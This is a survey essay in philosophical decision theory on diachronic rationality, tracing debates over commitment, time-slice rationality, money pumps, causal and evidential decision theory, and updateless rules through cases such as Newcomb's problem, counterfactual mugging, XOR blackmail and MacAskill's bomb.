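People act on past decisions every day without a contract or fine to make them. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, tries to explain why this is reasonable. He rejects what he calls strategic accounts, and he counts McClennen's as one. On these accounts, a decision works by adding an incentive, such as the wish to keep a reputation for steadfastness or to avoid wasting one's preparations. Ferrero objects that such an incentive would keep pushing a person towards the act even if she now judged it a mistake.

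In his view, a past decision stands in for the thinking the agent would otherwise have to repeat. It gives her what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to leave other considerations unweighed. The merits of the act stay as they were. She may rely on the decision under four conditions:

- Her earlier self was not irrational or weak-willed when she made it.
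- She is in no better position to decide now than she was then.
- Her earlier self decided on the basis of the cares and values she has now.
- She can expect that, thinking it through afresh in conditions as good as the earlier ones, she would reach the same conclusion.

An earlier decision can still change what she does. If she is now too nervous to think clearly, relying on it may keep her from choosing badly. But it moves her only towards what she would choose at her best.

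This is nearly the reverse of van Fraassen's Reflection, which has a person trust her later self because that self will know more. On Ferrero's account, the earlier self deserves trust only as long as the present self does not know more. The rescued traveller knows more, since she can see that she is in town, and she would keep the money if she reconsidered from scratch. The woman with the toxin has learned nothing unexpected by the afternoon, but she too would decide differently if she reconsidered from scratch. Ferrero's conditions therefore support following through on most everyday decisions, but they give neither woman a reason to do what she planned.

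### One person as several decision-makers

Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality gives the earlier self no special standing. *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's review of Hedden's book, quotes the book's two central claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden also holds that a person's options are only the decisions she can make now, so the question of which sequence of acts she ought to choose does not arise.

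In an online essay, DiGiovanni uses this view to argue against dynamic consistency. The planning self and the acting self have the same values but different evidence, and neither body of evidence is privileged. The acting self should treat the planning self only as another agent she may have to coordinate with.

DiGiovanni's argument depends on the difference between binding and intending. If the planning self can bind the acting self, she should, and time-slice rationality is enough to justify it. But forming an intention does not bind anyone, just as announcing support for a social norm does not oblige others to follow it. Suppose someone facing two transparent boxes says she is sure she will take only one, because she will recognise that as the rational choice. DiGiovanni asks in what sense it would be rational. The acting self can see what is in both boxes and gains nothing by leaving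 one behind. Only the planning self gains, and only from a forecast that her later self will leave one behind.

One objection is that some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, so if intentions did not bind later selves, nobody could rationally finish anything. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes in that time, or else the intention itself causes the behaviour and leaves nothing to decide. When people do influence their later selves, something makes the planned act more attractive when the time comes. Someone who has made the effort to get to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine motivating oneself in the same way to leave visible money on the table.

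Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, puts the opposite intuition well. In the desert, the traveller would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay, so Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies by supposing that the traveller's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, meets the pair in town, and the frail and harmless driver demands that the mother burn $5. Nobody, he argues, would ask why the mother doesn't just burn it.

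The comparison leaves out the driver's forecast. In a closer parallel, the driver would have stopped in the desert only because he foresaw that the mother would burn the money. On DiGiovanni's view, she would still have no reason to burn it. Readers who think the traveller should pay may well think that this mother should burn the money, so the example is unlikely to persuade them.

DiGiovanni accepts that it can be worth convincing oneself in advance that carrying out plans is rational. This is a reason to acquire the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. DiGiovanni also suspects that people overrate their own commitments and give up money for plans that never bound them. In some arguments, no earlier self made the plan, so there was no commitment to keep.

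### Losses spread over several choices

Defenders of dynamic consistency often appeal to money pumps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a standard one. Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. He starts with computer C and $100. He trades C for B, B for A, and A for C, which leaves him with computer C and $97.

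Foresight does not always help. In a version by Tom Dougherty, a woman with the same kind of circular preferences owns an apple pie, a blueberry pie and a cherry pie. Whatever she does, she will be offered three swaps at 10 cents each: cherry for blueberry, blueberry for apple, and apple for cherry. She prefers to make each swap whether or not she makes the others, so knowing what is coming gives her no reason to refuse any. She accepts all three and ends up with the same pies and 30 cents less.

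A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and it too can be spread over time. Van Fraassen's weather forecaster is vulnerable to one because his probability for rain is sure to fall from 50% in the evening to below 20% by morning. In the evening, a bookmaker can sell him a $50 ticket that pays $100 if it rains, then buy it back in the morning for $20. The forecaster finds both prices acceptable, so he loses $30 whether or not it rains.

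People who accept dynamic consistency consider this kind of sure loss a sign of irrationality, because nobody would choose it if they were choosing the whole series of acts at once. DiGiovanni denies that the acting self has any duty to prevent the loss, since that self chooses only the last act. The loss results from decisions by two agents, and neither controls both. The earlier agent can still avoid it. For example, a forecaster who foresees that he will sell a ticket for $20 in the morning should not buy it for $50.

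A follower of Hedden can also criticise these people without adding up their losses. Alex has all three of his preferences at once, so a requirement on preferences at a single time is enough to rule them out. If the forecaster trusts his manual, he should have adopted its figure in the evening, as he would have adopted a trusted colleague's. A resolute chooser can instead avoid the loss by planning to decline all three pie offers and then declining them, even though each time she would rather swap. The losses in these examples therefore don't show which side is right. A better test would be a sure loss for someone whose beliefs and preferences are rational at every moment.

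### Predicting a later choice or settling it

A sophisticated chooser treats her later choices as facts to predict, while a resolute chooser treats them as things she can settle now. The difference matters in the stock example of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. Nothing prevents him from writing the review, but he knows he tends to put things off. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If he relies on prediction, he should accept only if he would then have a better than even chance of writing the review. If he may treat the writing as settled by his present decision, he should accept.

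In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White defends the use of such predictions against several objections. One, from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, is that deliberation leaves no room for prediction. Someone wondering whether to get up learns nothing useful from the fact that she will probably stay in bed, because she can overturn that prediction by getting up. White agrees, but points out that the argument covers only her present choice, not her later ones. Even for present choices it needs an exception, since the traveller in Damascus can treat her own leaning as evidence of where Death is waiting.

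Berislav Marušić objects that a person who predicts something that is up to her treats it as if it were not up to her. White's example is someone who would like to call their mother on Mother's Day but will probably say something cruel once she answers. White thinks this person should probably send an email instead. A caller who expects to be cruel admits that no resolution made now will settle what happens on the phone, but can still hold themselves responsible for everything they say.

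White does not think every prediction of this kind justifies a second-best act. Pierre has learned a friend's secret and knows he will let it out sooner or later, so he tells it now, while it will impress the people he is with. A simple calculation of expected value may favor this. Under White's limit on opportunism, however, nobody may use an expected failing to gain benefits that they would have to give up if they were better or stronger-willed. The limit would allow Pierre to tell the secret now if his reason were that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do more harm.

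In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that predicting and deciding answer different questions. Evidence bears on whether a person will do something, and reasons for acting bear on whether to do it. Even if she is certain what she will do, she still has to decide, though she need not ignore the prediction when she does. For example, a woman considering whether to become a whistle-blower may be certain that her resolve will hold. That certainty can be one of her reasons for starting, even though she will still have to make the later choices herself.

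On this account, Procrastinate's trouble is that he predicts he will act differently from how he wants himself to act. He has to plan around his own later decision as if someone else were going to make it. Hieronymi regards this as ordinary weakness of will and thinks Procrastinate should decline the invitation.

The hitchhiker case is harder because it is unclear whether the traveller who keeps her money is weak. Procrastinate's later self falls short of standards he accepts even while putting off the work, whereas the traveller in town does exactly what EDT and CDT advise. If McClennen is right, she has a defect that her self in the desert must either overcome or spend resources managing. On Hedden's view, she has no defect, and her self in the desert is dealing with someone who shares her values but has different evidence. White and Hieronymi explain how to plan around a lapse, but their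 accounts do not settle whether keeping the money would be one.

### Newcomb Insurance

The rescued traveller learns something between making her plan and acting on it. In Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz analyses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the agent learns nothing about the world between her two choices, and her values stay the same.

She first chooses whether to take one box or both. The clear box is empty this time, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. Before anyone opens it, she must bet on whether he predicted her choice correctly. A bet that he was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

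| Sequence | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated follower of CDT begins with the bet. She is almost certain that the predictor was right, so she will bet that he was. With a 99% predictor, that bet is worth $24 and the opposite bet is worth −$24. She then takes her later bet as fixed and compares the boxes. If p is her credence that he expected her to take one box, the causal values are:

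- one box: 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75
- both boxes: 25

Taking one box is better if p is above one half, and taking both is better if it is below. Whichever she decides on will then look better to her, because deciding makes her confident that the predictor foresaw it. She therefore ends up taking either one box or both, and in each case betting that he was right. Reversing both her choice of boxes and her bet would have paid $50 more, whatever the predictor expected.

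Ahmed directs this at the main argument for taking both boxes in the original problem, which is that nobody should choose an act she knows is worse for her than some identifiable alternative. He thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences, and CDT violates the version for sequences. EDT violates that version too. With a 99% predictor, EDT assigns $123 to taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, more than to any other sequence. But followers of EDT never accepted the principle, and they carry out the plan they would choose in advance.

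Schwarz replies that the principle for single acts rests on the idea that an agent should make the most of the situation she is in. At the first stage she controls only the boxes, and at the second only the bet. To gain the extra $50 she would have to change both, and she can't do that at either stage. Similarly, two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both be better off if both had cooperated, but neither can bring that about. Someone who treats the four rows of the table as four options credits the agent with control she lacks.

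If she did have that control, she might be worse off. Schwarz's follow-up, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds the option of letting a fair coin decide between one box and two. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land. An agent who could fix both of her choices at once cannot settle on any of the original four sequences, because settling on one makes another look better. Her only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. An agent who makes the choices one at a time can take one box, bet that the predictor was right, and expect $125, so she should decline the power to bind her later self if someone offers it.

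For any given contents of the box, the coin plan does at least as well as the other approach. Both yield $125 if the box is full, but if it is empty, the coin plan yields $25 while the other approach loses $75. However, the box is full only half the time for agents who toss the coin. This example relies on Schwarz's preference for the most valuable equilibrium. A more permissive version of CDT, which allows any ratifiable act, lets the agent carry out the coin plan.

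Gallow's comment on that follow-up gives an example that is harder to explain away. A woman picks one of three boxes arranged in a ring, and may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next box in the ring. The predictor has left nothing in the box he expected her to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the box before it. Let x be her credence that she will keep her first box. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, so exchanging is worth $40 more whatever x is, and CDT always recommends it. She therefore pays $60 for a box that is almost certainly empty and that she could have picked for free at the start.

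Schwarz answers that she should stay undecided at the first stage, and that she may keep her box if the predictor cannot foresee how her indecision will end. If he can, she has to exchange the box, and Schwarz admits that this is worrying. Schwarz's point about control still holds, since she cannot go back and pick again. But here, unlike in the coin example, she would gain from a device that stopped her later self from acting.

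### Acts and whole plans as evidence

EDT has its own difficulty with sequences of choices, because it is unclear whether an agent should treat only her next act as evidence or her whole plan. Everitt and colleagues, who study artificial agents that are part of the world they act on, define action-based EDT, which conditions on the next act alone, and policy-based EDT, which conditions on everything the agent would do from then on. They prove that CDT does not split in this way, because an act treated as an outside intervention gives the agent no evidence about facts already in place.

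In one of their examples, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% predictor, and starting with even odds that the box is full, the main plans have these values:

| Plan | Action-based EDT | Policy-based EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box whatever she sees | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
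| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The two versions of EDT disagree most about an agent who looks in the box before choosing. Under the action-based rule, she has even odds of finding it full, because looking is no evidence about what it contains. The policy-based rule also counts her plan to take one box whatever she sees as strong evidence that the box is full. Once she has looked, however, under both rules she takes both boxes, so counting the whole plan as evidence does not make her keep to it. Everitt and colleagues consider only plans that the agent would still want to carry out, which excludes looking and then taking one box, so under either rule she refuses to look.

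In another example, the two rules recommend different first steps. An agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite, which is worth −10 to her if untreated. Going to a doctor, who would remove any parasite, is worth −4. If she stays at home, she may meet a kitten. Healthy agents always meet one, and infected agents meet one 20% of the time. Of the agents who meet a kitten, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet it, which is worth 1. Under either rule she would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be a sign of infection. Under action-based EDT, staying at home is worth about −4.3, so she goes to the doctor. Under policy-based EDT, her plan to leave the kitten alone is also a sign of health, which raises the value of staying at home to about −3.5, so she stays.

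The second figure depends on a quirk of the model. An infected agent who meets no kitten still performs a meaningless second act, which has only a 50% chance of matching her plan, so the plan looks like stronger evidence of health than it is. Without that act, the policy-based value of staying at home falls to about −5.1 and both rules recommend the doctor. The underlying idea works better if she conditions on being the sort of agent who *would* leave a kitten alone, whether or not she ever meets one. Her chance of infection is then 20%, and staying at home is worth −2.

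## Choosing as a self who had not yet seen the evidence

An agent who follows an updateless rule asks what plan she would have made if someone had described her situation to her before she knew how it would turn out, and then acts on that plan. She can do this even if she never actually made a plan, so the prior self she defers to may never have existed.

### How the rule works

Let P₀ be the prior self's credences, and let π be a policy, which assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. An updateless agent takes two steps:

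1. She finds the policy with the highest value V₀(π) = Σ P₀(O | π) × U(O).
2. When she observes x, she does what that policy assigns to x.

She uses her observation to determine which part of the policy to carry out, but not to revise the credences by which she ranks the policies.

Such an agent may seem to ignore her evidence, but in everyday cases she acts just like someone who updates on it. Suppose that her response to x affects neither whether she observes x nor what happens if she observes something else. The value of a policy is then

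V₀(π) = Σ P₀(x) × [Σ P₀(O | x & π(x)) × U(O)]

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over outcomes. Each observation has its own term, so the best policy makes every term as large as possible. The part in brackets is the expected utility of an act for someone who has updated on x.

Wei Dai, who proposed the first updateless rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw an agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a standard scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, as ordinary updating would.

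In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that this works in general. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. If she judges by her prior, it seems she should order avocado. Abram Demski, who defends updateless rules, replied that the best policy by that same prior is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. The updateless rule differs from ordinary updating only if one of the formula's two assumptions fails, so that her response to one observation affects either what she observes or what happens after a different observation.

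### Two versions of the rule

Wei Dai's agent is a computer program in a world that is also a program. The world may run the agent's program in several places, for instance because a predictor simulates it. The agent picks the output with the best consequences across all the worlds it cares about, and it doesn't set a world's probability to zero even when its input rules that world out.

In its first form, this rule chose an output only for the input received, so an agent following it could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently after the other result. An agent that expects it would have taken $10 after the other result will take $10 now. Wei Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose a complete policy, which here means taking $20 after either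 result. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the revised version, in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, and then only has to look up its answer.

Meacham independently reached a similar rule in his work on agents who cannot bind themselves. In one of his cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will lose Eden, which is worth 10. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. Under both EDT and CDT she therefore takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

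Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, Eve should instead perform the act that belongs to the best comprehensive strategy, judged by her initial credences and utilities. She can take a large finite number of pieces and stop. She needs no willpower or earlier resolution, which distinguishes the theory from McClennen's resolute choice. But the theory's advice can be bad for people who won't follow it later. For an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar, the best strategy by her initial credences is to go there and not drink. Meacham concedes that on his theory she should go to the bar even if she expects to drink once she arrives.

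The two proposals differ mainly in what a choice settles. Wei Dai's agent treats its choice as settling the output of a computation wherever that computation runs. Meacham uses ordinary credences about possible worlds and says nothing about computation. His theory has an evidential and a causal version, which differ in how the agent supposes that she follows a strategy.

### Counterfactual mugging

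Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which a woman would lose $100 by deferring to her prior self. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells her that he has tossed a fair coin and that it landed tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay after tails. She had not heard of this arrangement before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

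By the credences of a self who does not know how the coin landed, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If he predicts correctly with probability R, paying is the better policy as long as R exceeds 0.505. But the woman knows that the coin landed tails. If she pays, she loses $100 and gets nothing for it.

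She might hope that a version of her in another branch of a quantum universe receives the $10,000. Nesov excludes this by stipulating that the coin lands tails in practically every branch. Only the version of her who would have existed if the coin had landed heads benefits.

EDT and CDT both recommend that she refuse. Both also imply that she should have signed a contract to pay, had one been offered early enough, but they differ on how early. Suppose Omega bases his prediction on a brain scan. Before the scan, both theories recommend signing. Between the scan and the toss, EDT still recommends it, because signing is evidence that the scan showed a person who pays. CDT doesn't, because signing can no longer affect the scan. For a follower of CDT, a prior self who only doesn't know the result of the toss may therefore not be early enough.

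One of Nesov's readers proposed a more ordinary version. A travelling lottery comes by while a woman is out, with two $100 tickets left, one of them worth $10,000. Her neighbour Bob buys one on her behalf, picks the wrong one and would like his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. As other readers pointed out, though, the woman has a friendship with Bob to protect and may want similar favours from him again. Omega's victim has neither reason to pay, so the comparison doesn't show that the victim should. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the $10,000 if he had thought the woman would refuse to cover a loss.

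Another reader imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* Omega. If the prior self assigns probability p to meeting this predictor and 1 − p to meeting Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Refusing becomes the better policy once p exceeds about a third. The prior self's advice therefore depends on how likely she thought each situation was, including those that did not arise.

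### Boxes one can see into

Transparent Newcomb keeps the usual amounts and the 99% predictor, but the woman can see into both boxes before she chooses. Versions of the case differ in what the predictor forecasts. In one, he fills the large box if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. In another, he fills it if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box *empty*. By the prior self's credences, the four possible policies have these values:

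| Policy | He forecasts her response to a full box | He forecasts her response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take only the large box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Large box only if it is full, both if it is empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Both if the large box is full, large box only if it is empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Under both EDT and CDT, she takes both boxes whatever she sees, and her expected payoff is $11,000 in either version. An updateless agent does far better on average. In the first version, when she sees the million, she takes only that and leaves the $1,000 she could also have had. In the second, she takes both boxes if the large one is full, but if the predictor errs and she finds it empty, she leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

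An agent that follows Everitt and colleagues' policy-based EDT also evaluates whole plans. Unlike an updateless agent, though, it ranks the remaining acts again after looking, and it then takes both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the results vindicate the person who leaves the $1,000 behind, because people like her nearly always see a full box. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this person is rich but chooses irrationally, because taking both boxes would guarantee her $1,000 more. On Schwarz's view, this is a case in which most irrational people leave with a million dollars and most rational people leave with $1,000. Both sides accept the figures in the table but disagree about whether a policy's average result is relevant to what someone should do in one of the situations it covers.

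### The termite letter

In the cases so far, an updateless agent gives up money that followers of EDT and CDT would keep, but in a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, usually called XOR blackmail, she keeps money that a follower of EDT would give up. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter, which explains all this, only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay.

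Once she has the letter, paying is good news because it means she has no termites. Under EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she pays. She refuses under CDT because paying cannot affect whether she has termites.

The prior self agrees with CDT that the homeowner should refuse to pay. Suppose the chance of termites is 10% and the predictor never errs. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse receives the letter only if she has termites, so her expected loss is $100,000. A homeowner whose policy is to pay is just as likely to have termites, but she receives the letter only if she has none. She therefore receives it 90% of the time instead of 10%, and pays $1,000 each time, which raises her expected loss to $100,900.

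Joe Carlsmith varies the case so that the policy does affect the termites. Once a year, this predictor sends everyone a letter and gives termites to those he expects not to pay. By the time the letter arrives, paying can't change who has termites, so followers of CDT refuse and get termites every year. Followers of EDT pay and have none. The prior self also prefers to pay in this case. Carlsmith finds paying more intuitive here than in the original case. He worries that it could encourage blackmail, so he supposes that the predictor doesn't want money and would send the letters however people responded.

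### Who receives the gains

Demski distinguishes two kinds of updateless reasoning by who benefits. In the first, which he calls all-upside, the agent who makes the choice benefits. Suppose a predictor with limited computing power forecasts a woman's choice in Newcomb's problem from general facts about how she decides. She has more computing power, so she can reconstruct the predictor's reasoning and learn what he put in the opaque box before she chooses. If she treats the answer as evidence, she will take both boxes whatever it is. The predictor can foresee this, so he leaves the opaque box empty. If she chooses as a self who had not done the calculation, she takes only the opaque box and finds the million in it.

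In the second kind, which Demski calls mixed-upside, only other possible selves benefit, and the agent who chooses no longer believes that they exist. Counterfactual mugging is the standard example. The difference matters to the idea that an agent should act as though she had committed herself in advance. An agent who does this in Newcomb's problem will probably find that the predictor foresaw her choice and that she has become a millionaire, while an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging finds only that she has $100 less.

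Demski thinks a theory could easily deliver the gains in all-upside cases without those in mixed-upside cases, and one might want a separate mechanism for each. All-upside cases allow fairly objective guarantees, because the agent does better in the situation she is actually in. In mixed-upside cases, whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior, so Demski expects to need compromises.

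Transparent Newcomb is harder to classify. The woman who sees a full box gets the million herself, so the benefit does not have to go to a counterfactual self. But the million is already in front of her when she chooses, and leaving the $1,000 behind will not add to it.

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a symmetrical variant of the mugging. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks her for $100 whichever way it landed. He then pays her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid after the *other* result. An updateless agent ends up with $9,900 either way, and an agent who always refuses gets nothing. This may not show that everyone should evaluate whole policies, because an agent will still refuse if she considers only worlds in which the coin landed as it did and treats her response to the other result as fixed.

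However, an agent can reach the better outcome without caring about counterfactual selves. If she knows that she would reason the same way after either result, paying now is strong evidence that she would have paid after the other one, and so that Omega is about to give her $10,000. A follower of EDT would therefore pay, as long as paying raises the probability of the reward by more than one percentage point. She could still consistently refuse in the original mugging, where paying is not evidence of any reward. The variant counts against ignoring such evidence, but it does not show that an agent should pay in the original mugging.

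### The bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless rule. MacAskill's main objection to it is that it sometimes requires an act that the agent knows to be worse. According to his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if a person is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings the most. The objection applies equally to the updateless rule.

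In his example, a woman must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who is now long dead simulated the woman to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if she expected the woman to take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She also left a note saying that she expected the woman to take the right box and so put a bomb in the left one. The woman is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

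Under both EDT and CDT, she should pay the $100. But from her prior self's perspective, a policy of taking the left box even if she sees the bomb has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing her, and it almost always saves her $100. Paying would be the better policy only if burning to death were worse than losing $10²⁶. People accept far greater risks of death when they drive across town to save $100. Under the updateless rule, she should therefore take the box with the bomb.

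MacAskill considers this worse than any of EDT's or CDT's strange recommendations. He anticipates the reply that nobody is completely certain of anything, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski argues that a decision problem must include how agents come to be in it. The story about the bomb implies that other outcomes were possible, and given the story's probabilities, taking the left box is the best policy. Another defender of functional decision theory compares MacAskill to someone who mocks the passengers on a crashed plane for boarding it. The comparison fails on the disputed point, because the passengers did not know that their plane would crash, while the woman knows that there is a bomb in the box.

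One supporter of updateless rules grants that a version of MacAskill's argument works, at least for human beings, depending on what the simulated woman saw in the predictor's simulation. If she saw an empty left box, she took it, and the predictor's forecast did not depend on how she would respond to a bomb. The best policy is then to take the left box if it is empty and the right box if the left one contains a bomb, as MacAskill recommends.

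If the simulated woman saw a bomb too, a woman who sees one has to consider that she may be the simulation. If she cared equally about both women, she would take the left box, so that the real one almost always keeps her $100. But most people care especially about themselves. A selfish woman takes the right box, because the left one will kill her if she is real, and she may have nothing to lose if she is the simulation. Updateless rules usually assign utilities to whole worlds, which cannot represent her special concern for whichever of the two women she is.

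Meacham had already answered a more general complaint, that a person should do what is reasonable by her current credences rather than her initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint assumes the standard theory that he is questioning. If it means following the best strategy, an agent who follows his theory is already reasonable. He thinks the choice between the theories should depend on which gives the right verdicts in particular cases, but this answer is weaker once the bomb is one of those cases.

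*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) keeps the updateless verdict about the bomb but explains it as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This explanation may make the verdict easier to accept for someone who had planned to take the left box. It helps less if no past self considered the problem, because then there is nobody to cooperate with.

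### Guaranteed Payoffs and the better-informed friend

An agent need not be updateless to reject Guaranteed Payoffs. The rescued hitchhiker violates it if she pays her driver once she is in town. Anyone who thinks she should pay for reasons beyond gratitude or honesty already has to make an exception to the principle.

Carlsmith argues that Guaranteed Payoffs also supports the appeal to a better-informed friend in Newcomb's original problem. The friend knows exactly what each choice pays, so she is applying the principle when she advises taking both boxes. Some people take one box in this problem but are shocked by violations of Guaranteed Payoffs. Carlsmith warns them that taking one box has much in common with those violations.

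This puts less pressure on a follower of EDT than it may seem to. Her reason for ignoring the friend disappears once she has looked for herself, so she can accept Guaranteed Payoffs and take both boxes when they are transparent. Someone who takes one box because she would have wanted to commit herself to doing so has no such reason to take both in transparent Newcomb, because she would have wanted to commit herself to leaving the $1,000 there too.

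Carlsmith doesn't regard violations of Guaranteed Payoffs as decisive against a theory, and he thinks part of the dispute is verbal. Everyone agrees that it is good to be the kind of person who pays the driver and to be able to make binding commitments. The remaining question is whether to call the payment itself rational. But Carlsmith also sees the principle as a safeguard. An agent who is willing to throw away value for certain, on the advice of a self she never was, could end up doing almost anything if she misjudges what that self would advise.

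### Advising a person or designing an agent

MacAskill suggests that a causal theorist can judge dispositions separately from acts, as some do in Newcomb's problem. The theorist can then say that the best act is to take the right box, even if the best disposition to have had before the forecast was to take the left one. CDT and updateless rules would then apply to different questions and need not conflict.

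Demski rejects this division in a later essay, which defends updateless reasoning without claiming that it is always correct. An adviser considers a person's present beliefs and the acts open to her, then recommends one. A designer evaluates a whole decision procedure by how well it does when placed in a problem. The problem may involve running the procedure more than once, including for situations that a predictor only imagines. Demski thinks the designer's conception is better, even for problems that contain a single choice, because an adviser cannot tell whether an agent who follows the advice could be in the situation described.

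In the smoking lesion problem, if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and smoking would be no sign of the lesion. If only one smoker follows CDT and knows it, the statistics about other people may not apply to her. Either way, the problem gives her beliefs that would be false or unwarranted for someone who decides as she does. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when agents follow that procedure. Demski thinks it is unfair to fault a procedure for its results in a problem not calibrated for it.

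Whether ordinary updating is enough then depends on how strict calibration has to be. Demski prefers a fairly loose standard, which lets a predictor ask what an agent would do on seeing a full box even if the real box is empty. Judged by average results in problems that meet this standard, the updateless rule is optimal. Its followers leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb and pay Omega. A stricter standard requires accurate beliefs even in the situations that a predictor imagines. An agent who seems to see a full box must then allow that she may exist only in the predictor's imagination. Given that uncertainty, she can reach the right decision by ordinary updating.

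Demski prefers the looser standard because it covers more problems, but admits that the two could be equally expressive. The rule also has the disadvantage that an updateless agent needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply. EDT and CDT need only the agent's present beliefs (including, for CDT, her causal beliefs).

An adviser can resist the argument at the start. David Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people with little self-knowledge, and they may well face problems that are not calibrated for them. The woman with the bomb in front of her could also use advice, and learning that agents with a certain policy usually never see a bomb doesn't help her.

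Demski's second argument starts from agents found in nature. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and its other parts mostly serve the same ends. An agent's decisions belong together in a similar way, so good advice should not set them against one another. By one test, an agent's decisions conflict if some other procedure would be better from the standpoint of at least one of them and worse from the standpoint of none.

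### Caring less about worlds already ruled out

This test is weaker than the updateless rule, and Demski uses it to accommodate people who refuse to pay Omega. An agent may be unsure what she ought to care about, including which possible worlds matter. Suppose she groups the worlds accordingly and accepts a policy only if no alternative would make one group better off without making another worse off. If all the worlds form a single group, she is an ordinary updateless agent and pays. If worlds where the coin landed heads and worlds where it landed tails are separate groups, she is allowed to refuse, since paying makes the second group worse off. In the symmetrical variant, the test still rules out refusing after both results, because paying after both would leave each group $9,900 better off. Demski describes this picture as unfinished.

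Wei Dai has considered a simpler compromise, on which a person cares less about worlds that her evidence has ruled out without becoming indifferent to them. Let w be the weight she gives such a world, compared with 1 for a world that is still possible. In Omega's game she should pay if

w × (reward after heads) > $100

With a reward of $10,000, she pays if w is above 0.01. In Wei Dai's own example the reward is $101, and a fully updateless agent would still pay. With the partial weight, she pays only if w is above 0.99. Partial weighting fits the reaction of someone who would give up a little to benefit her counterfactual self greatly, but wouldn't give up $100 so that this self could have $101.

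The compromise brings back some of the conflict that updateless rules were meant to remove. If w is 0.5 and the reward is $150, the policy of paying is worth $25 before the toss, when both worlds are still possible, so she would like to commit herself to it. After tails, she values the reward at only $75 and refuses to pay. Her evidence has changed what she cares about, so her earlier and later selves want somewhat different things.

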